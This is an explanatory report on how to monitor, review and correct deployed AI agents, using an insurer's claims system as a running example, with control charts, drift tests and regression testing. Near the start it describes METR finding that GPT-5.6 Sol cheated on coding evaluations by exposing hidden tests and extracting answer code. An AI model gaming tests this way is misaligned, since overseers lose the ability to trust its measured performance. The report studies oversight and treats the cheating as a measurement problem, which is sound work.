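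The choice made a far larger difference when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and measured how consistently the model finished each one.

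METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

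| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tests.

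Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get past the checks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating works only if the remaining tasks resemble the ones that drop out, which was doubtful here.

Cheating should usually count as failure for a system in use, because an overseer wants the job done within the rules. The insurer should also report the number of violations separately, since an agent that splits payments needs a different correction from one that misreads quotes. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the insurer should use the same instructions when it compares two versions of the agent.

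The insurer could learn little about burst-pipe claims from even a robust time horizon. A 50% success rate is far too low for paying claims, and the tasks in METR's test are about software. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

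Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. But data from real use have their own problems, because the people using the agents choose the tasks.

### What operators record about agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on how people supervise an agent. It analyses the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the table, a "turn" begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

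| Measure | Finding | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | The median was about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | Harder tasks lengthen turns; a faster model shortens them |
| Sessions in which users let Claude act without approving each action | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions | Users may trust the agent more, or may only have changed a default setting |
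| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Users may see more mistakes, or may watch more closely |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 | The agent may need less help, or staff may check less |

Approvals and interruptions are easier to interpret together. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, which on its own could suggest that they have stopped supervising. They also interrupt the agent more often, which on its own could suggest that the agent has become worse. Anthropic attributes both changes to users watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but some of the people who approve everything in advance may have stopped paying attention.

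The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% were because users had received enough help to continue on their own.

Anthropic examined individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to check afterwards can receive the least supervision.

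Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. But Anthropic sells these agents, and its figures show when people stepped in, not how many mistakes they missed. Most of the evidence also comes from programming, where a user can often run the result to see whether it works. The insurer can't test a repair quote this way.

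### Success with and without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

A success rate that includes these tasks does not measure what an agent can do alone. Suppose the insurer's agent completed 180 of the 200 burst-pipe claims correctly, counting the split payments as successes, and handlers stepped in on 100 of the 180. The success rate is 90%, but the agent succeeded without help on only 80 claims, or 40%. A manager who planned staffing around the 90% would not have enough handlers. The insurer should therefore record, for each intervention, how long it took, why it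 happened, and whether the agent asked for help or a handler noticed a problem.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

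OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*). Suppose researchers give agents only those two types of work, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other type. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agents have not improved at either type. Overseers should compare success rates within each type of task before concluding that an agent has improved.

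A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which counted agents across many industries, found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The newer figures do not replace this finding because none of them can be converted into a share of all deployed agents. Anthropic counted turns, sessions and tool calls involving its own models, and OpenAI counted tasks inside one laboratory.

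They suggest that the 68% may be out of date, since some agents now work for much longer and on harder tasks. But greater capability would not automatically change the figure, because many of the teams in the 2025 study had deliberately limited their agents to keep them reliable. To find out whether practice has changed, researchers would have to ask a similar range of organisations the same question again.

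## Telling real deterioration from chance

The insurer's specification requires emergency checks whenever wrongful denials exceed 6% of claims in a month. Even if the true rate stays at 5% all year, a random monthly sample of 400 claims will show a rate above 6% in about one month in seven, so the insurer would start unnecessary emergency checks about twice a year. A higher threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the insurer would then take longer to notice a real increase in wrongful denials.

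### What may have changed

When the error rate really does rise, the right correction depends on the cause. One possible cause is a change in the inputs, which Dolin and colleagues divide into two types. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but each case keeps the same correct answer, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In a label shift, one correct answer becomes more common, as a flu diagnosis does in winter.

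A label shift can raise a system's overall error rate even when its error rate within each class stays the same. The insurer's system wrongly denies 6.25% of valid claims and wrongly pays 10% of invalid ones. If invalid claims grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 7% to 0.6 × 6.25% + 0.4 × 10% = 7.75%.

In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the correct answers change, as when the insurer's policy begins to cover phones left in taxis.

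The model or the software around it can also change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures that ordinary monitoring misses, lists a supplier's unannounced update separately from a change in the inputs. It also lists prompts that grow longer over time, which can worsen a model's output without any update.

Finally, the grading can change. *MOSS* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model judge to monitor search and recommendation systems. The judge's supplier could replace it without notice, so the tool records which judge produced each set of grades. Even a change in the prompt or response format made two of the judges tested materially worse.

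| What changed | Example at the insurer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More luggage claims in August | Compare error rates within each type of claim; if they are steady, the new mix explains the rise |
| Correct answers | The policy now covers phones left in taxis | Look for recent errors that would have been correct under the old rules |
| Model or software | The supplier replaces the model | Run 200 stored claims through the system again and compare the decisions |
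| Grading | Handlers start to accept bank statements as proof | Have handlers regrade old decisions without seeing the earlier grades |

### A control chart for the insurer's error rate

A control chart plots a measure over time, with upper and lower limits that the measure seldom crosses by chance. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s, and manufacturers still use it.

Until now, the insurer has graded a random sample of 400 claims a month. One point a month makes for a slow chart, so suppose it pays handlers to grade 400 a week, which takes about 133 hours. The baseline error rate, estimated from the handlers' grades, is 7%. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits for a proportion, which are three standard errors above and below the baseline:

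limits = baseline ± 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) / sample size)

For an expected error rate of 7% and a weekly sample of 400, the standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) = 1.28 percentage points. Limits three standard errors either side of the expected rate are therefore 3.2% and 10.8%, and the analyst investigates any week outside them. A very low rate also needs explaining, because handlers may have started to overlook errors.

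If nothing has changed, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control. On a weekly chart, that means about one false alarm every seven years.

A real decline in performance can take weeks to show on the chart. If the true error rate rises to 10%, each week's figure has about a 29% chance of crossing the 10.8% limit, so detection takes 1 / 0.29 = 3.4 weeks on average. There is about a 1 in 16 chance of no alarm after eight weeks. If the true rate rises to 9%, the weekly chance is only 10%, and detection takes about ten weeks on average. With 400 claims a month instead of 400 a week, it would take about ten months.

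These figures assume the insurer knows its baseline. If it estimated 7% from a single sample of 400, the true rate could easily be 8%, and the chart would produce a false alarm about once a year. Grading 4,000 claims over ten weeks would reduce the baseline's margin of error to 0.8 percentage points.

### False alarms against delay

Setting the limits two standard errors from the baseline lowers the upper limit to 9.6%. The analyst would then detect a rise to 10% in 1.6 weeks on average, but would get a false alarm every 22 weeks instead of every 370.

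Whether the narrower limits are worth having depends on the costs of errors and false alarms. The system decides about 2,300 claims a week, so a rise from 7% to 10% adds 69 errors a week, at an average cost of about 330 each. Detecting the rise 1.8 weeks sooner saves about 41,000. If each false alarm costs 5,000 to investigate, the narrower limits add about two false alarms a year, at a cost of 11,000. They are therefore worth having if such a rise happens once a year, but not if it happens once in five years.

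Some analysts keep the wide limits and add rules about patterns, such as a long run of points above the baseline, but these rules also increase false alarms. *Shewhart control chart rules*, documentation from the software maker Analyse-it, gives an example in which added rules raise the false alarm rate from one in 370 points to about one in 92.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the latest week with earlier ones. Each week, the analyst works out how many standard errors the error rate is above the baseline, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to last week's total. She replaces any negative total with zero:

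new total = max(0, old total + (error rate − baseline) / standard error − 0.5)

A total above 5 is an alarm. Suppose the total is zero when the handlers begin to find more errors:

| Week | Errors in 400 claims | Error rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 8.5% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 38 | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 35 | 8.75% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 38 | 9.5% | 5.5 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single week came near 10.8%. The total was last at zero just before week 1, which suggests the decline began around then, so technicians can start by reviewing the changes they made at that time.

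The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average detection times for both kinds of chart. The next table adapts the comparison to the insurer, with all figures in average numbers of weeks. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

| Method | Between false alarms | To detect 8% | To detect 9% | To detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three standard errors | 370 | 54 | 10 | 3.4 |
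| Control chart, two standard errors | 22 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 465 | 16 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

The cumulative sum produces fewer false alarms than the standard control chart and detects a rise to 9% in about half the time. It is barely faster at detecting a rise to 10%, and the control chart is faster for larger jumps, so many analysts run both.

After a repair, the analyst can start the total at 2.5 instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. For a rise of one standard error, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

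### Checking on a schedule or continuously

An analyst who checks once a quarter can pool 13 weeks of grades and measure the error rate to within 0.7 percentage points. But if the rate rose to 10% at the start of the quarter, the system would make about 900 extra errors before she looked. With the weekly control chart, it would make about 240 on average before she detected the rise.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Each statistical test at the 5% level has a one-in-20 chance of one. If the analyst tests every week's grades, her chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

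A sequential test limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often she looks. A simple version divides the 5% among the weeks:

chance allowed in week t = 5% / (t × (t + 1))

This allows 2.5% in the first week and 0.8% in the second, and the allowances for all weeks add up to 5%. By week 52, though, a single week's error rate would have to exceed about 12.3% to cause an alarm.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops a sequential test that accumulates evidence as data arrive. The user chooses what counts as harm, such as errors or their cost, and the limit on false alarms holds even while the inputs keep changing. But the test uses the average since monitoring began, which responds slowly if performance worsens late. If the insurer's error rate is 7% for 40 weeks and then 10% for ten, the average is only 7.6%. This kind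 of test therefore suits monitoring in the first weeks of a new version better than monitoring in its second year.

Expert grades are expensive, so prediction-powered methods combine a few of them with many predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies these methods to sequential testing.

### Tests that need no correct answers

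Software can compare this month's inputs with last month's without any grading. Suppose luggage claims rise from 20% to 35% of all claims in August. A standard test will flag the change immediately, but it can't show whether the system is making more mistakes. If the system gets 12% of luggage claims and 5.75% of other claims wrong, the overall error rate rises from 7% to 7.9%. If it instead gets 3% of luggage claims and 8% of other claims wrong, the overall rate falls from 7% to about 6.3%.

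With enough data, such tests also flag changes too small to matter. At 10,000 claims a month, a rise in the share of luggage claims from 20% to 21.2% would be statistically significant. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, describes teams that see their data drift but often don't get the correct answers soon enough to tell whether performance has fallen.

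Newer methods try to flag only harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as a warning sign. When two models give different yes-or-no answers to the same case, one of them must be wrong, so growing disagreement suggests growing error. In tests that included a large set of hospital records, the method produced few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly. The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also controls the false alarm rate while the analyst checks continuously.

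Tests of the inputs alone miss pure concept drift, and comparing models doesn't help if all of them learned the old policy. The insurer can use these tests to decide when to grade extra claims, but it still needs to grade a regular random sample.

### The proposal for routine statistical monitoring in medicine

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools. That review examined gaps in reporting, so some of the other tools may have had unreported plans.

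They would test for a fall in performance separately from a change in the data. The performance test raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that the fall exceeds a tolerance agreed in advance:

performance before − performance now > tolerance

Suppose the insurer will tolerate a rise of two percentage points, from 7% to 9%. A week at 11% is outside the control limits, so the rate has probably risen above 7%. But the analyst would need a week above about 11.4% to show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 9%.

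Reviewers can also check whether the distribution of errors across item types has changed. If the system improves on phones and gets worse on luggage, the overall error rate can stay at 7% while travellers get worse results.

Dolin and colleagues suggest saving expert time by having experts label the most informative cases, such as those on which several models disagree. Hospitals can also use earlier outcomes in place of slow ones, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, although these substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

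An alternative is to let the model keep learning from new cases. Dolin and colleagues object that this requires correct answers to be supplied frequently, can make the model follow random fluctuations, and leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine. The last objection seems especially strong in medicine, where someone may need to work out why a patient received a diagnosis.

The paper proposes tests but does not report a field trial, and it excludes language models. The insurer can still use the performance tests, because they need only right-or-wrong grades. Comparing inputs is harder, because claim forms contain free text and the tests need more data as inputs become more complex.

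### A decline that monitoring missed

The methods above work best when performance drops on one date and stays down. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, according to Anthropic.

Small effects are also hard to confirm. The evaluation that eventually exposed one of the changes showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks correct, each version would need a separate run of about 1,400 tasks for the drop to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

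Fortune reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. An overseer who has not yet confirmed a decline should tell users that she is still checking, because the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. The insurer can test its own monitoring similarly. Technicians could take a copy of the system that customers do not use and make its lookup tool return an empty page for one policy in 20, then have handlers grade the results and see how long it takes for an alarm to be raised.

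### Watching many groups and measures

Suppose a fault doubles the error rate, from 7% to 14%, on the 10% of claims that include a photographed receipt. The overall rate rises only to 7.7%, and the control chart would take about two years to detect the change. A separate chart for these claims, with 40 graded a week, would detect it in five or six weeks.

But every added chart brings more false alarms. If the insurer follows ten groups on two measures, it has 20 charts. Assuming the charts are independent, limits at three standard errors will produce a false alarm about every 18 weeks. With limits at two standard errors, each week has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm.

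The insurer could widen all the limits to 3.8 standard errors, which would bring the total back to one false alarm in about 370 weeks. But a chart based on 400 claims would then take about nine weeks to detect a rise to 10%, instead of 3.4. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the share of alarms that are false to a level overseers might accept, such as one in ten.

A simpler approach is to respond to an alarm from one of many charts by grading a fresh random sample from the group that chart tracks. If chance caused the alarm, the new sample will probably look normal. The analyst should not reuse the claims that caused the alarm, because she picked that group for its bad figures.

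### A fresh baseline after an update

A supplier's update can make the old limits useless even when it improves the system. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 7% to 5%, and a later fault raises it to 8%. With the old upper limit of 10.8%, the analyst would need about a year to detect the fault. Recalculating the upper limit from the 5% baseline lowers it to 8.3%, and she would detect the fault in two or three weeks.

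A new baseline can also hide a decline. If an update raises the error rate from 7% to 9% and the analyst recentres the chart on 9%, the alarms stop. Several small declines could go unnoticed this way, each absorbed into the baseline before the next. The insurer should therefore compare the old and new versions on the same claims before switching, and keep its target and its 6% threshold for wrongful denials unchanged.

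Frequent changes to a system leave little time to collect a baseline for each version. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect drift monitoring. If the insurer rewrites the system's instructions every two weeks, it will have only 800 graded claims per version and a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Grouping minor changes into one release every ten weeks would give it 4,000 claims per version, although urgent repairs should not wait.

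## Review meetings, structured feedback and correction

Suppose that on 1 June the insurer's policy begins to cover phones left in taxis, but nobody updates the copy of the policy that the AI system consults. The system keeps denying these claims, so wrongful denials rise from 500 a month to 620, or 6.2% of all claims. This exceeds the insurer's 6% threshold, so the claims director has to call a review.

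*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Its template has entries for which signals overseers watch and how often, how they judge the risk, who decides and by what rule, and what they can then do. Researchers who know each field filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans. These worked examples show what a review can include, but they aren't trials, so they don't show how much harm a review prevents.

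### What sets off a review

In the head-scan example, a hospital uses an AI system to look for signs of bleeding in the brain. Radiologists check its output for each patient. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers hold weekly or monthly reviews to look for patterns across patients. They also hold a review after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or an update. In the insulin example, routine reviews take place every quarter, with an extra one after a safety incident.

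The insurer needs both kinds of trigger, so it holds a monthly meeting and calls an extra review after an alarm on a control chart, a month above the 6% threshold, a leak of customers' data, or a change to the model, the instructions or the policy. The law may also require some reviews. If the policy change had triggered a review in May, technicians could have run 20 invented taxi claims through the system and found the fault before it affected a customer.

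How often to hold scheduled reviews depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers graded 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. The agent's reliability changed even between logged releases. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change associated with a release. The five-week figure is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes, but it is a reason to doubt that quarterly reviews are enough for a system that changes often.

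Their model also gives a formula for the best interval in weeks, which balances the cost of reviews against the cost of acting on old information:

best interval = √(2 × cost of a review / weekly growth in the loss)

If a review costs the insurer 8,000, and the weekly loss from acting on old information grows by 1,000 each week after a review, the best interval is four weeks. The total cost is 4,000 a week, compared with 5,000 for reviews every two or eight weeks. The formula assumes gradual change and precise grading, so the insurer still needs event triggers for sudden faults.

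### From evidence to a decision

The claims director, an analyst, a senior handler, a technician and someone from the complaints team meet in early July. The claims director decides, because the insurer's specification makes that person responsible. Having one named decision-maker avoids a risk that Gaube and colleagues found when they filled in their template for hiring, where two people had formal oversight duties and each might leave a problem to the other.

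The analyst brings the month's grades, the appeals, the change log and a list of outstanding corrections. Handlers graded 1,600 claims in June and found 99 wrongful denials. Nineteen of these involved phones left in taxis, compared with none in May. The change log shows the new policy, but the stored claim files show that the system retrieved the old wording.

People at the review meeting also need to know who did the grading. At micro1, one reviewer graded 0.79 standard deviations lower than another on the same batches. When the stricter reviewer took over about half of the grading, this alone would have lowered the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores levelled off, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. They could make this adjustment because both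 reviewers had graded interviews from the same batches. A manager who saw only the raw scores might have reversed a useful release.

Next, the group decides how serious the fault is. In the hospital example, reviewers consider how many patients a problem affects, how long it persists and what harm it does. The insurer uses four levels:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A refusal letter is accurate but clumsy | Improve the wording in the next release |
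| 2. Moderate | One valid claim denied, with no sign of a pattern | Pay the claimant; discuss the case at the monthly meeting |
| 3. Serious | The same error in many claims, or wrongful denials above 6% | Hold a review within two working days |
| 4. Critical | A letter reveals another customer's medical details | Stop sending letters at once; hold a review the same day |

The taxi fault is at level 3. The claims director has five options:

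- **Continue** without changes, if the rise was probably chance.
- **Restrict** the system, for example by having handlers check some of its denials.
- **Correct** the fault.
- **Roll back** to an earlier version. This would not help here, because every earlier version used the old policy.
- **Stop** the system and have staff decide all claims.

At 20 minutes each, deciding 10,000 claims a month would take about 3,300 hours, or 20 full-time handlers. The insurer no longer employs that many, so it can stop the system only if it has arranged for extra staff or is prepared to keep customers waiting. Gaube and colleagues mention that many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. The insurer should plan its own fallback in advance.

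The claims director decides to restrict the system and correct the fault. Handlers will check every phone denial, about 600 a month, until technicians fix the fault. This will take 200 hours a month. Checking only claims that mention a taxi would take less time but would miss claims that say "cab" or "Uber".

The handlers also reopen all phone denials since 1 June. The 19 wrongful denials came from a sample of about one claim in six, so roughly 100 other customers are owed money.

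### A structured feedback record

Structured feedback is a set of findings in a fixed form that names the case, the criterion breached, the severity and the correction required. This is the insurer's record for one of the taxi claims:

| Field | What it contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Reference number and date | Claim 61842, decided on 12 June |
| Version | Model, instructions and documents in use | March model; instructions 14; January policy |
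| Output | The decision and the stated reason | Denied: "phone left unattended" |
| Correct output | The decision the customer should have received | Pay 240 |
| Evidence | Documents that support the correct output | Taxi receipt; clause 7 of the June policy |
| Criterion breached | The relevant line of the rubric | "Does the policy cover this kind of loss?" |
| Severity | Level and reason | 3: the same error affects other taxi claims |
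| Cause | Suspected or confirmed | Outdated policy; confirmed by running the claim again with the new one |
| Correction | Changes to the system and help for customers | Replace the policy text; pay the claimant; reopen phone denials since 1 June |
| Owner | Person responsible and deadline | Policy technician, 10 July |
| Test | Result needed to close the record | Correct in ten runs out of ten; no wrongful denials in the next 30 valid taxi claims |
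| Status | Open, or closed and by whom | Open |

By contrast, a handler's remark that "the answers feel worse lately" includes no claim to run again, no date to match with the change log and no way to tell when the problem is over. The remark may still be correct, so the analyst should ask for a recent example and grade some extra claims. She should not ask technicians to change the system based on the remark alone.

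A long form can discourage people from reporting anything. A participant in workshops run by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests, such as pop-up surveys, unless they are unhappy. At the insurer, software can fill in the case, version and output. The handler adds the correct output, the evidence and the criterion, and leaves the cause and the correction to a technician.

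### How feedback reaches the system

Most deployed models do not learn from a review unless someone changes something. The insurer can act on feedback in five ways. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| What changes | Speed | How to reverse it | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hours | Restore the old text | A new line may affect unrelated claims |
| Reference material | Hours or days | Restore the old documents | Old and new documents may contradict each other |
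| Tools or permissions | Minutes to remove a permission; days or weeks to build a tool | Restore the old settings | Tighter permissions create work for staff; new tools can fail in new ways |
| Further training | Weeks or months | Return to the earlier model, if the supplier has kept it | Behaviour may change on any type of claim, and the cause is hard to trace |
| A different model | Days to switch, weeks to test | Switch back while the old model is available | Instructions written for the old model may work less well |

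Reversing a change restores the system but does not undo decisions already made. Further training on examples from customers' ratings carries an extra risk, because the model may learn to please customers instead of deciding correctly.

The cause of a fault should determine the remedy. The taxi fault came from outdated reference material, so technicians should replace the document. Adding an instruction to pay for phones left in taxis would contradict the system's copy of the policy, and someone would have to remember to delete the instruction if the cover ended.

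*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such changes at the bank BMO, where an AI agent audits documents submitted with mortgage applications. The software edits the agent's "skills", written procedures for particular tasks, without changing the model. A compliance officer can read and approve each edit.

Experts at the bank usually flag a wrong result and say what it should have been, but they do not state the general rule behind the correction. To find the rule, several AI models each examine a different batch of failures and propose edits. By default, the software drops an edit to a skill unless enough models proposed changing that skill, so one odd case is less likely to change a procedure.

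Finding more faults has limited use if nobody has time to fix them. In Zhang and Esposito's model, evaluation has no value if its findings cannot change what gets repaired. If the insurer's reviews find 12 faults a month and its technicians can fix four, further grading can help them pick the worst four, but hiring another technician would probably do more good.

### Turning a failed case into a permanent test

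A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. To turn claim 61842 into one, a technician removes the customer's personal details and saves the form, the receipt and the date of the loss. She records "pay 240" as the correct result and has software run the claim before every release. If the policy changes again, she updates the correct result or retires the test.

The software should run each test claim ten times, because the system's decisions vary and one correct result could be luck.

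The technician should also write variations on the saved claim, such as a phone left in a minicab, a laptop left in a taxi and a phone left on a café table. The system might learn to handle the saved claim and still get similar ones wrong. It might also start paying for every lost phone, because a language model can apply a new instruction more widely than its writer intended.

An overall pass rate can hide new errors in one type of case, so Shu and colleagues check each category separately. A new version must satisfy this condition in every category:

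new pass rate ≥ (1 − tolerance) × pass rate at the start of the round

With a tolerance of 5%, a category that starts at 90% must stay above 85.5%. If the software compared each version with the one before it, ten small losses in a row could reduce the minimum to about 60% of the starting rate. Comparing every version with the one at the start of the round prevents this. Losses could still build up from one round to the next, so the insurer should also compare each release with one fixed earlier version.

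When a round of edits resolves a case, the software adds the case to a permanent pool and tests later versions on a sample from it. This makes new edits less likely to bring back old faults.

Shu and colleagues evaluated the method on 420 cases from the bank's production system, using half to improve the skills and half to test the result. They report a better balance of accuracy and cost than the other methods they tried. But each half had only 70 cases per category. A pass rate of 90% on 70 cases has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the method could miss a small decline in one category. The researchers also work for the bank, and other organisations have not yet confirmed the result.

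### Checking that the correction worked

Passing the regression tests is enough to release the correction, but not to close the record. Handlers check the next 30 valid taxi claims and find that the system has paid them all. With 95% confidence, the wrongful denial rate for these claims is no higher than about 10%. The old version denied nearly all of them, so the correction clearly helped. The handlers also check some newly paid phone claims, in case the system now pays claims it should deny.

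Checks should take longer where mistakes are more dangerous. Gaube and colleagues write that changes to air traffic systems often need several weeks of simulation without an incident before anyone uses them.

Outcomes that the graders do not control can provide further evidence. At micro1, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is consistent with the better grades. But the firm had no comparable group of interviews outside the evaluation programme, so Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the programme caused the improvement. The insurer could similarly compare appeals over phone claims with appeals over other claims.

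Someone other than the technician who made the correction should then close the record and lift the restriction. If the tests fail, the record stays open and handlers continue to check phone denials.

### Performance reviews for AI agents

Some researchers have modelled reviews of AI agents on staff appraisal. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, software that organises AI agents like the employees of a company with a human chief executive. After every three projects, an AI "HR manager" reviews each participating agent's completed tasks, the share of its work that passed review, and how well it worked with others. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, with coaching, different tasks and closer supervision. If it fails one more review, the software removes it and looks for a replacement.

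The feedback changes the agent's written working principles, not the underlying model. Specific feedback can also lead to a new tool. In one demonstration, a human tester reported that the images for a fighting game were not properly divided into frames. The system gave its "art designer" agent a new skill for cutting them up, and the agent then produced usable images.

OneManCompany succeeded on 84.67% of tasks in a test with 50 software projects, 15.48 percentage points more than the best earlier result. This does not show that performance reviews help agents, because the system also used a team of agents, had supervisors approve each piece of work, and ran partly on a newer Claude model than the best earlier entry did. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the effect of the reviews separately.

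Ren and Ahn also compare their method to reviewing an employee, but they concentrate on making the conclusions traceable. Their fixed rules use AI models' answers to factual questions to sort each conversation into one of four groups:

- "Blocked" if the user gave up or became frustrated.
- "Struggled" if the user had to repeat or repair something.
- "Censored", meaning unknown, if there was only one exchange and no sign of trouble.
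- "Smooth" otherwise.

Of 107 conversations with a business-analysis agent, 13 were classed as blocked, 34 as struggled, 46 as censored and 14 as smooth. A reviewer who counted every conversation without visible trouble as a success would have included the censored ones and reported 60 successes instead of 14.

Traceable rules are also easier to correct. One rule searched for a Chinese word meaning "human", but 87% of its matches came from the term for "artificial intelligence", which starts with the same characters. The team then corrected the rule. An overall score from an AI model would not have revealed such a mistake.

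Ren and Ahn tie each proposed correction to a measure that should improve. For example, users could launch a report of more than 10,000 characters by typing one or two characters, and prompts of up to five characters failed 7.3% of the time. The proposed correction is to ask the user for clarification before starting the report, and the team will judge it by whether that failure rate falls.

They also tested the check that new versions will have to pass. When they split users at random into two groups with no real difference between them, a test that treated every exchange as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of splits. Accounting for the similarity between exchanges from the same user, and adjusting the thresholds, cut this to 4.5%.

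The improved check was not very sensitive. The overall failure rate would have to rise from 3.6% to 6.8% for the check to detect the change 80% of the time. The tests used past conversations with artificial faults, and none of the proposed corrections had reached users when the paper appeared. Ren and Ahn had no human grades to confirm that the AI models' factual answers were right.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

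Staff appraisal is a useful model for gathering several kinds of evidence and checking that reviewers apply the same standard, but a poor guide to what should happen after the review. An employee can remember a conversation with her manager and apply it to a new case, whereas an insurer's AI system will treat the next taxi claim as before unless someone changes its instructions, documents, tools or model.

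Employers give staff time to improve, partly because learning takes time and partly because one person's mistakes affect a limited number of cases. An AI system can repeat a mistake in every relevant case from the day the mistake first appears. In OneManCompany, four failed reviews lead to removal. If the insurer waited for four failed monthly reviews, about 480 customers would lose their payments because of the taxi fault.

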